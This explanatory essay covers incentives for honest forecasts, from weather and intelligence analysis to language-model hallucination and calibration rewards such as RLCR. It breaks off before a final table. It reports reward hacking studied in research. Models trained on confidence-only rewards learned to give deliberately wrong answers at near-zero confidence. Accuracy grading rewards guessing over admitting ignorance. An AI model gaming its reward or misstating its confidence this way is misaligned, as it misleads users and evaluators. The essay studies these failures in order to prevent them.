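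Witkowski and colleagues turn this payment into a lottery for one prize. With two contestants, each starts with a 50% chance of winning, and the organiser shifts those chances by half the difference between their Brier scores. When Ana and Ben both report honestly, Ana's chance is 48.5% if the permit arrives and 58.5% if it doesn't, or an average of 50.5% given her beliefs. If she says 95%, her average chance falls to 49.4%, so she no longer gains by exaggerating.

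However, the lottery barely favours the better forecaster. If the permit arrives, Ben has only a 51.5% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other truthful contest with two forecasters and one event picks the more accurate forecaster more often. They also prove that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly the best policy in every situation. For contests with several events, they run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As events are added, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%, but honesty is strictly best only if forecasters believe that the events are unrelated. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends the method to forecasters who report round after round and plan ahead.

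Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, as far as they know, no meaningful competition has ever used such a lottery. With n contestants, the lottery may need on the order of n log n events to find the best one, while the usual contest needs only on the order of log n if everyone is honest, a very large difference when there are a thousand contestants. Organisers also dislike telling a contestant who had the best score that someone else won the draw.

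WOMAC tries to reduce the role of luck by comparing each forecast with an average of the most accurate other forecasters' reports, instead of with the outcome. An event with a 5% chance will sometimes happen, and a forecaster who sensibly said 6% then gets a Brier penalty of 0.88. If the other forecasters' average was 4%, the penalty under WOMAC is only 0.0004. The average always excludes the reports of the forecaster being scored.

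Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium (no forecaster gains by being the only one to misreport) if the organiser can score against the true probabilities and forecasters' errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve. They don't prove it for WOMAC, which scores against an estimate of those probabilities. They tested WOMAC on a 2023 contest with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters, and on a US government tournament with 58 questions and 304 forecasters. In both, a forecaster's WOMAC score on some questions predicted their accuracy on others better than the ordinary score did. The forecasters weren't competing under WOMAC, so the data show only that it measures skill more reliably.

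Contestants might try to guess what the best forecasters will say. Srinivasan and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, because the method picks those forecasters by their accuracy on real outcomes. The problem seems more serious for an advisor with rare information. If Ana has learned privately that the city will refuse the permit, while the best forecasters give approval an 80% chance, she receives a penalty of 0.61 for honestly reporting 2%, whatever the city does.

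### Blame for missed rain

An advisor with no rivals may still care about more than its score. Weather forecasters are the usual example. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote that people don't mind a sunny day after a forecast of rain but curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that if its rain forecasts were unbiased, "we'd probably be in trouble".

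To see how blame distorts a report, suppose that a forecaster minimises its Brier score but counts the penalty w times over when it rains. If it believes the chance of rain is q, its best report is

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

A forecaster reports honestly when w = 1, but with w = 4.3, a forecaster who believes that rain has a 5.5% chance will say 20%.

Those numbers match The Weather Channel's actual record. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected the channel's forecasts for 42 US locations over 14 months. The channel issued a same-day forecast of 20% 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of those times. In a book passage quoted by Econlib, Silver claims that most commercial forecasts have such a "wet bias", that it is probably deliberate, and that it gets worse the more a forecast is aimed at consumers.

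The rest of the record fits this explanation less well. With w = 4.3, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% should say 81%, but Bickel and Kim found that the channel's near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Viewers might blame the channel only when it rains after a forecast that sounded dry, which would limit the bias to low numbers. Bickel and Kim instead suggest that the bias came from how the channel produced its forecasts. Its forecasters edited a description, such as "partly cloudy", rather than the probabilities themselves, and a program then adjusted the underlying numbers to fit. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry and seems to have treated all such probabilities as nearly the same.

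A larger study also weakens the claim about commercial forecasts in general. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) checked almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts overstated the chance of precipitation by an average of about 3 percentage points in the cool half of the year and less than 1 point in the warm half. Its forecasts for three to seven days ahead understated the chance. Its forecasts for eight and nine days ahead overstated it by about 2 points, although its human forecasters rarely changed them. CustomWeather, another commercial provider, understated the chance on average at every range.

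The US National Weather Service, which Silver praised for its calibration, gave chances of rain that were also too low on average, by as much as 6 points for warm-season forecasts three days ahead. Some of this may be because the Service left out chances of 0% and most chances of 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%. These averages don't rule out a wet bias at particular probabilities, such as 20%. But a forecaster's fear of complaints can't explain errors in numbers that no forecaster edited. The Weather Channel's low same-day forecasts did have a wet bias, but the evidence that anyone intended it is mostly anecdotal.

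### Cautious intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts might also expect more blame for overconfidence than for underconfidence. A client will remember that an analyst said 95% and was wrong, but few people will complain if the analyst says 75% about something that was nearly certain.

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, but they were underconfident by an average of 7.6 percentage points. They were more underconfident on hard questions than on easy ones (a median of 10.6 points against 4.4), and on questions that mattered more to policy makers (7.1 against 4.4). The result for hard questions was unexpected because people in most laboratory studies are more overconfident on harder questions.

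Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials. Analysts who only wanted to protect themselves would often have given forecasts near 50%, but forecasts between 40% and 60% were rare. All the analysts were accountable, so the data can't show whether accountability made them cautious. The numbers also appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so the policy makers who might have complained saw words such as "very unlikely" instead.

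Mandel's simpler explanation, in Policy Options, is that people who are usually right have little room to be overconfident. This could explain some underconfidence overall, but not why the analysts were more underconfident on the hard questions, where they did worse. A follow-up study by Mandel and Barnes, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely". It again found underconfidence, and found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

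Mandel and Barnes corrected the analysts' caution by replacing each number with a more extreme one from the analysts' own scale, so that 75% became 90% and 40% became 25%. This cut the typical gap between forecasts and observed frequencies from 12.7 points to 4.6. The correction can't help with forecasts that nobody can score. Of 2,315 unconditional forecasts in the original reports, 372 had no number because their wording was too loose ("could" or "might"), and another 381 had no clear outcome, usually because the forecast was imprecise. An analyst who wanted to avoid being found wrong would be safer with one of these than with a cautious number.

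### Reputation for being well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an expert who has private information and whose only reward is a reputation for being well informed. Clients compare the expert's report with what happens, then update their opinion of the expert. The expert typically doesn't want to report honestly, even though nobody in the model wants the clients to make a mistake.

Suppose everyone knows that permits take about 100 days. An advisor reads the application and finds signs that point to 140 days. These signs are as reliable as the 100-day figure, so the advisor's honest estimate is the average, 120 days. A client who expects honesty and hears "120" will infer that the signs pointed to 140. If the permit then takes 120 days, as the advisor expects, the client will conclude that the advisor read the application badly. The advisor can look better informed by saying "110",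 which leads the client to infer that the signs pointed to 120.

The advisor therefore has a reason to move its report towards what everyone already believes. But clients who understand this will stop taking the number at face value, and the advisor will then want to adjust it further, so precise reports lose their meaning. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that in equilibrium the expert can credibly convey only part of its information, perhaps no more than "slower than usual". This means a client may be able to believe only a vague report, even if the advisor has nothing to hide.

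A contest encourages forecasters to move away from the consensus, because a forecaster who copies it can't outperform the others. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combine this motive with the motive to stay close to the consensus in one model and estimate it from data. Because both motives can affect forecasts, how closely the forecasts cluster doesn't prove how much the forecasters agree.

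Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputation model in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people paid for seeming well informed were more likely to report honestly when the outcome was more uncertain. When the common expectation is weaker, advisors gain less by shifting their reports towards it. Participants were also more honest when the evaluators assumed all reports were honest.

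### Admitting ignorance

In *I Don't Know* (2020), Matthew Backus and Andrew Little model experts who want to seem competent and who sometimes face questions that nobody could answer. They conclude that checking whether predictions come true is often not enough to make these experts admit ignorance. The client also needs to learn whether the question was answerable.

Suppose half of all experts are competent and half of all questions are answerable. A competent expert knows the answer to every answerable question but finds "yes" and "no" equally likely on the rest. An incompetent expert finds them equally likely on every question. If all experts are honest, anyone who gives an answer must be competent. An expert who says "I don't know" could be a competent one facing an unanswerable question but is more likely to be incompetent, so the client puts the chance that this expert is competent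 at one in three.

An expert who doesn't know the answer will therefore want to guess. If nobody checks the outcome, guessing convinces the client that the expert is competent. If the client does check, the guess is right half the time. Even if the client treats every wrong answer as proof of incompetence, guessing gives the expert an average reputation of 50%, compared with 33% for admitting ignorance.

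Now suppose the client later finds out whether the question was answerable. If it wasn't, anyone who gave a firm answer was bluffing. A competent expert facing an impossible question will then say "I don't know", because that keeps its reputation at 50%, while guessing would reduce it to zero.

Incompetent experts are harder to deter from guessing, because they can't tell which questions are impossible. If everyone else is honest and the client checks only whether questions were answerable, an incompetent expert's reputation averages 50% after guessing and 25% after admitting ignorance. If the client also checks the outcome, guessing averages 25% too, so the expert no longer gains by it. In practice, a client could ask other experts whether the evidence could have settled the question, or include a few questions that nobody can answer.

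### Advice that decides what gets scored

So far, the advisor's report has not affected which prediction the evaluator checks. But people often ask for predictions to help them choose between options, and they only see how the chosen option turns out.

Suppose a client can apply for a permit with design A or design B, and the advisor believes A has a 70% chance of success and B has 5%. The client will submit whichever design the advisor rates higher, then score the advisor on that design alone. If the advisor is honest, the client chooses A, and the advisor's expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If the advisor says 3% for A and 5% for B, the client chooses B, and the expected score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Misreporting cuts the advisor's expected penalty by more than three-quarters but lowers the client's chance of success from 70% to 5%.

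Log loss doesn't help, since the expected penalties are 0.61 for A and 0.20 for B. Both rules are still proper for each design separately, but the advisor can choose the easier prediction, the one further from 50%. When A has a 70% chance, the advisor prefers any B with a chance below 30%. The client can't discover this from the advisor's record, which will look excellent. About 5% of the designs the advisor rated at 5% succeed, and no one submits the designs it talked clients out of.

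Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*. No scoring rule that treats success and failure alike can solve it, because such a rule scores a 5% chance of success as highly as a 95% chance. An evaluator can solve the problem in two main ways, and both have drawbacks.

The client can choose at random some of the time. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, show that honesty can be strictly best for every option if the client gives each one some chance of being chosen and divides the penalty by that chance. Suppose the client submits the design with the higher stated chance 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An honest advisor's expected penalty is

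0.9 × (0.21 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475 / 0.1) = 0.2575

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor would expect the same penalty if the client favoured B. It therefore gains nothing by steering the client, and falsely reporting 3% for A raises its expected penalty to 0.71.

This requires the client to submit the worse design one time in ten, which lowers the chance of success from 70% to 63.5%. Doing so only one time in a hundred would lower it by less than a percentage point, but the client would have to multiply the penalty by 100 in those cases, so one unlucky case could outweigh the rest of the advisor's record. The client must also be willing to act on the worse option. A hospital could hardly give one patient in ten the treatment it believed to be worse just to keep its advisor honest, though it might already have data from a randomised trial.

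The other approach gives the advisor a stake in the client's success. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, work out which payments lead an expert both to recommend the best option and to predict its result honestly. A simple example is to subtract the Brier penalty as usual and add one point if the chosen option succeeds. An honest advisor who believes that the option has chance q then expects

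q − q(1 − q) = q²

This is 0.49 for A and 0.0025 for B, so the advisor recommends A. Once the client has chosen A, the bonus doesn't depend on the number the advisor stated, and the Brier penalty makes 70% the best report.

A bonus that is too small can lead the advisor to recommend the worse option. With a bonus of half a point, an advisor choosing between options with a 20% and a 5% chance of success would expect to score −0.06 by recommending the first and −0.0225 by recommending the second. The client also learns less than under the random method, because the advisor has no reason to be accurate about B as long as it ranks B below A. A client who later has to fall back on B can't rely on the advisor's estimate for it. The score also depends partly on luck, since an advisor whose clients have good options scores higher than an equally skilled one whose clients have poor options.

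### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it describes. Suppose a well-known advisor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this year, and worried depositors respond by withdrawing their money. If the advisor says 0%, the bank has a 10% chance of failing. Each percentage point added to the forecast adds 0.8 points to that chance, so a forecast of 100% makes it 90%.

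The only forecast that matches the chance it creates is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both have a better expected score of 0.10, because the bank probably survives after the first and the second causes a run on it. Under log loss, the best reports are about 4% and 96%, and both do better than 50%. Neither score gives an advisor trained on it a reason to prefer calming the depositors to ruining the bank.

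## Why do models trained on log loss and graded on accuracy guess instead of hedging?

Pretraining on log loss gives a language model well-calibrated probabilities. These determine how often the model gives each answer when asked repeatedly, so someone who asks only once can't see them. Later training and testing mostly count correct answers, and under that scoring a guess does at least as well as "I don't know."

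### A calibrated model that doesn't hedge

In pretraining, log loss scores the model's prediction of the next word. Suppose the training text contains a thousand questions about permits like the client's, 700 answered with a flat "Yes" and 300 with a flat "No". The model minimizes its average log loss on that word by giving "Yes" a probability of 70%, for the same reason that an advisor with a 70% belief does best by reporting 70%. But the client never sees that probability. The software draws a word at random using the model's probabilities, so the client gets a flat "Yes" 70% of the time and a flat "No" 30% of the time.

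This serves the client worse than always giving the likelier answer. If 70% of such permits arrive, always predicting arrival is right 70% of the time, but the random reply is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. The client could estimate the 70% probability by asking the same question fifty times and counting the replies, but hardly anyone does that.

The model can also write "probably", but it learns when to do so from people who were expressing their own doubts, not the model's.

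Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this spread of answers is calibrated in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They used trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Nearly all the base models (models with only pretraining) were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

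The proposed explanation for calibration is that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its log loss. Suppose a base model gives "Yes" a 70% probability on questions where "Yes" is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would cut its average log loss on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should find this improvement if the model can tell, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer.

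Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of this argument, but it correctly predicted an exception. When a base model reasons step by step through a maths problem, it usually can't predict its final answer in advance, and it becomes poorly calibrated. On grade-school problems, the models' most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of their samples, so they were underconfident.

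### Why log loss leads to false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining would lead a model to state plausible, confident falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if its training text contained no falsehoods.

The argument starts with calibration. If all the statements to which the model gives a probability above some cut-off made up 60% of real text but only 50% of what the model writes, scaling up their probabilities and scaling down the rest to compensate would lower the log loss. If training has already made all such improvements, the gap between the two percentages (δ in the paper) must be close to zero.

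Next, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to take this test by marking an item as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

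error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − V/E − δ

The factor of two comes from the two ways to fail the test:

- The model marks an error as true. It must then give that error a probability above 1/E when writing, but the error makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the test error rate.
- The model marks true statements as errors. Suppose these statements make up 40% of real text, and so 20% of the test. Because the model is calibrated, about 40% of what it writes also has a probability below the cut-off. True statements can account for very little of that 40%, since there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. Nearly all of it must be errors.

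For example, if a person's birthday never appears in the training text, there is one true date and 364 false ones, and the model can do no better than give each a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model marks every date as false, including the true one, and gets half the test wrong. Leaving abstentions aside, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

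The last step estimates how often a model will face a question whose answer was missing from its training text. It uses Alan Turing's finding that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a collector's net are the only ones of their species in the net, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but counting them helps estimate how many others it never saw.

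The full theorem subtracts some small terms. If s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and N is the number of examples, then with at least 99% probability the error rate for birthdays is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s at 20% and δ at zero, this minimum is 15.3% for ten million examples and 18.9% for a billion.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because log loss trains a model to abstain as often as writers do rather than whenever it lacks the answer. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen. On other questions, it abstains exactly as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. If writers decline to give a birthday half the time, the model declines half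 the time on birthdays it hasn't seen, and nearly all its other replies to those questions are wrong.

### What the theorem leaves open

The birthday result assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask the same mix of questions that appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail. The result also assumes that nothing else in the text helps predict the answer, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for most of what people ask an advisor.

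The minimum can also be far below the actual error rate. Books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places, so the share of references seen only once should be low, but language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem implies little about models after tuning, because tuning can make δ large. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because the training text usually gives an answer. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) says that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. It points out that a system that answered questions using only a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

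In the theorem, "calibration" means that the model's outputs match the frequencies in its training text. A tuned model could fail this test by abstaining whenever it lacks a fact, even if the answers it gives clients with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an honest advisor has to hallucinate.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship on very simple models trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This gradual rise is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also grew.

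The researchers then made models less calibrated on purpose by repeating some of the training examples, in some cases as few as 5%. This reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The models improved by more often stating facts they had learned well, rather than by learning to admit ignorance.

### Grading on accuracy

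Later training could teach a model to abstain, but binary grading doesn't reward abstaining. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct. Kalai and colleagues call guessing a dominant strategy because an answer never scores lower than an abstention and sometimes scores higher.

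Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that guesses gets about 70 right and 30 wrong. The model that abstains gets 60 right and none wrong, but ranks lower on accuracy.

Binary grading, when used as a training reward, also removes the spread of answers that pretraining produced. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to 70% of clients and "No" to 30%, and "Yes" is right 70% of the time. "Yes" then earns 0.7 points on average and "No" earns 0.3, so reinforcement learning pushes the model towards always saying "Yes". Its accuracy rises from 58% to 70%, but a client who asks fifty times now gets the same answer every time and can no longer detect the 30% doubt. The reward also gives the model no reason to express that doubt in words, because "probably yes" earns the same point as "yes" from a lenient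 grader and nothing from a stricter one.

Most of the best-known tests use binary grading. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help should get 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors should get 5 or 6, so an honest abstention could score below a hallucination. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and one of the leaderboards comes from a larger collection that includes questions where "I don't know" is the right answer. But developers such as Google and OpenAI have reported results on several of the ten when releasing models.

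The effect on rankings is visible in two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini has lower accuracy than o4-mini, but 43% of the answers it gives are right, compared with only 21% for o4-mini. The two models seem able to answer about the same number of questions correctly. Under a prompt that gave credit only for correct answers, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Only about 9% of GPT-5-mini's additional answers were correct, so most of its earlier abstentions had avoided errors.

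Accuracy can also make a successful safeguard look like a step backwards. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Both error rates and accuracy fell:

| Model | Wrong, before and after | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 71% → 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 49% → 36% |
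| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 37% → 34% |

A developer who picks models by accuracy would reject the safeguard in all four cases. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the prompt how much credit an abstention earns.

These results show that grading on accuracy rewards guessing, but they don't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from benchmarks. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a developer can train a model to abstain often even though most leaderboards penalise abstaining.

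### Calibration before and after tuning

Calibration should get worse after pretraining if later training replaces log loss with other rewards, and researchers have seen this since at least 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the models assigned to each answer's letter. The largest base models were well calibrated, but models tuned with human feedback looked miscalibrated.

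Kadavath and colleagues mostly fixed this on several tests with a single correction, raising the temperature, which pulls all of a model's probabilities closer together. With two options, for example, doubling the temperature turns 97% into 85%. The options stay in the same order, so the tuned models must have retained much of the information about which answers were doubtful. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) similarly found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

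Instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, can also weaken calibration, even without rewards and even though it usually minimises log loss. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that it generally did so, most of all with a set of examples that closely resembled one another, and that the damage usually grew with more training. A likely reason is that log loss calibrates a model to its training text, and a few thousand similar replies don't represent the other text it will handle. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found overconfidence after instruction tuning in several open models, regardless of which examples their developers had used.

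Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the small model Mistral-7B. The base and instruction-tuned versions were both better calibrated than the third, which had also been trained on preferred and rejected replies. This fits the idea that moving away from log loss harms calibration more than instruction tuning does, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BaseCal* that every stage of tuning harmed the calibration of another open model, Olmo 2. They measured confidence differently, as the average probability a model gave to the words of its answer. For three tuned models answering trivia questions, this confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 17 to 34 percentage points. When they had each model's base version score the same answers, the gap shrank to 3 to 11 points. On another question set, SQuAD, using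 the base versions reduced the gap from 45–60 points to 21–32. Base models are therefore better calibrated than tuned ones, but not well calibrated on everything.

Clients see words, so a tuned model's stated confidence matters more to them than its internal probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than those probabilities. Stated confidence can still be very poorly calibrated on hard questions. *BAS* (2026) reports errors of typically 60 to 90 percentage points on SimpleQA. Replacing each stated number with one fitted to the model's past accuracy reduced the error to a few points, but no such correction can distinguish between answers that the model gave the same number.

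The chat format may add to the problem. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when the user supplies it.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten tuned models for signs of doubt that did not appear in their answers. They compared two scores from just before a model wrote its first word, one for its strongest candidate for starting an answer and one for its strongest candidate for starting an abstention, such as "I don't know". In about 98% of cases, the difference between the scores correctly predicted whether the model would answer.

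The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the time on questions that had no answer or whose answer was missing from the text provided. But if we pick one of these questions and one answerable question at random, the models lean more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the choice between answering and abstaining to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those they examined. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small separate program that used these components' activity chose correctly 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own inclination. The models therefore weren't fully using the information they had about what they didn't know.

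The study can't show that binary grading caused this, because it didn't compare models trained with different rewards. It also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, which are most of what SimpleQA measures. And the models leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the questions they could have answered, which a model that had learned only to guess would rarely do.

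## What happens when a model is rewarded for its stated confidence as well as its answer?

A developer can require a model to add a confidence to each answer, such as "70%", and score that number along with the answer. Unlike binary grading, this gives the model an incentive to report its uncertainty. But whereas a weather forecaster estimates the chance of a set event, such as rain, the model chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. If the reward for right answers is too small, the model can score well by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and attaching a confidence of zero.

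### Wrong on purpose

Suppose a client asks which city office handles permits for protected buildings. The model's best answer, the heritage office, has a 70% chance of being right. If the reward is minus the Brier score of the stated confidence, "the heritage office, 70%" receives −0.21 on average. "The fire brigade, 0%" receives 0, the highest possible reward, because the answer is wrong and its stated confidence is 0%. With log loss, the average rewards are −0.61 and 0.

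A model rewarded for its stated confidence as well as its answer can learn to give wrong answers with very low confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. An advisor would be doing the same thing by steering a client to a design that is almost sure to fail and stating very low confidence in it. A model can learn this without any plan to deceive, because training reinforces any reply that happens to combine a wrong answer with very low confidence.

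Tan and colleagues trained a small model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on several sets of maths problems and reading questions. When they rewarded only correctness, the model got 95% of the easy problems in one maths set right. When they based the reward only on log loss or only on the Brier score, it got no more than 0.03% right at any difficulty level in any set.

### A point for being right

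Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, keep the Brier penalty but add one point for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If c is the stated confidence, the rewards are:

- Right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²
- Wrong answer: −c²

Now let p be the chance that the answer is right. The model earns the point with probability p, and its expected Brier penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), so its expected reward is

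p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when the model states its confidence honestly. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. "The heritage office, 70%" now earns 0.49 on average, and "the fire brigade, 0%" earns nothing. The one-point bonus for a client's success worked for the same reason.

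RLCR still rewards guesses, but only slightly, and only if the model labels them as guesses. Under binary grading, an answer with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points. Under RLCR, it averages 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence and −0.27 if it states 90%. Even a guess with an accurately stated 5% confidence averages slightly more than zero, so this training gives the model no incentive to decline to answer.

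Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules can replace the Brier score if they are bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough. Log loss doesn't qualify because its penalty has no upper limit.

### RLCR in practice

Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. One set of experiments used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. The researchers removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The other set used 15,000 maths problems. They then tested each trained model on similar questions and on unfamiliar kinds, such as trivia for the model trained on maths.

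The calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, after sorting answers into ten bins by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
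| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 39 | 47.8% | 45 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 52.5% | 49 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 50.9% | 25 |

The base model did badly here because pretraining calibrates how often it gives each answer, not the confidence it writes down.

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on similar questions and removed most of the calibration error. Much of the gain on HotpotQA, however, came from lowering confidence overall. An advisor who said "62%" after every answer would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.236 (lower is better), compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for training on correctness alone. The RLCR model's confidence did distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, it was higher for the right one about 69% of the time, while the correctness-only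 model did no better than chance.

The prompt for RLCR also told the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. To separate the effects of the prompt and the reward, Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the correctness-only model. Its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 9 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

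On unfamiliar questions, an error of 21 to 25 points is still large. When asked the same question repeatedly, the trained models also sometimes gave contradictory answers with high confidence, so that the confidences added up to more than 100%.

### When giving up pays

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards resist the hack in general. They allow any payment f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, and set three conditions:

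1. Interpretability: as the stated confidence rises, the payment for a right answer rises and the payment for a wrong one falls.
2. Proper scoring: for any answer, the honest confidence has the best expected reward.
3. Best effort: if the model is honest about its confidence, its expected reward rises with its chance of being right.

A developer can check the third condition by confirming that, at the lowest confidence, the reward for a right answer is at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. As the chance of being right rises, the honest expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), which is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at that confidence. The first condition makes this difference grow with confidence, so checking the lowest confidence is enough. The Brier score alone fails because, at almost zero confidence, a right answer gets −1 and a wrong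 one gets 0. RLCR just passes because both get 0.

RLCR gives one point for a correct answer and uses the heaviest Brier penalty that never makes giving up more rewarding than an honest attempt. If the developer doubles the penalty, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of being right. This is negative whenever p is below 50%. At 40%, for example, an honest attempt earns −0.08 on average, while giving up earns 0. If the developer instead subtracts ordinary log loss from the correctness point, giving up earns more whenever p is below about 64.8%.

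Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on a version of HotpotQA with two of the sources removed at random. The table shows the share of questions that the 3-billion-parameter model got right after training with each reward.

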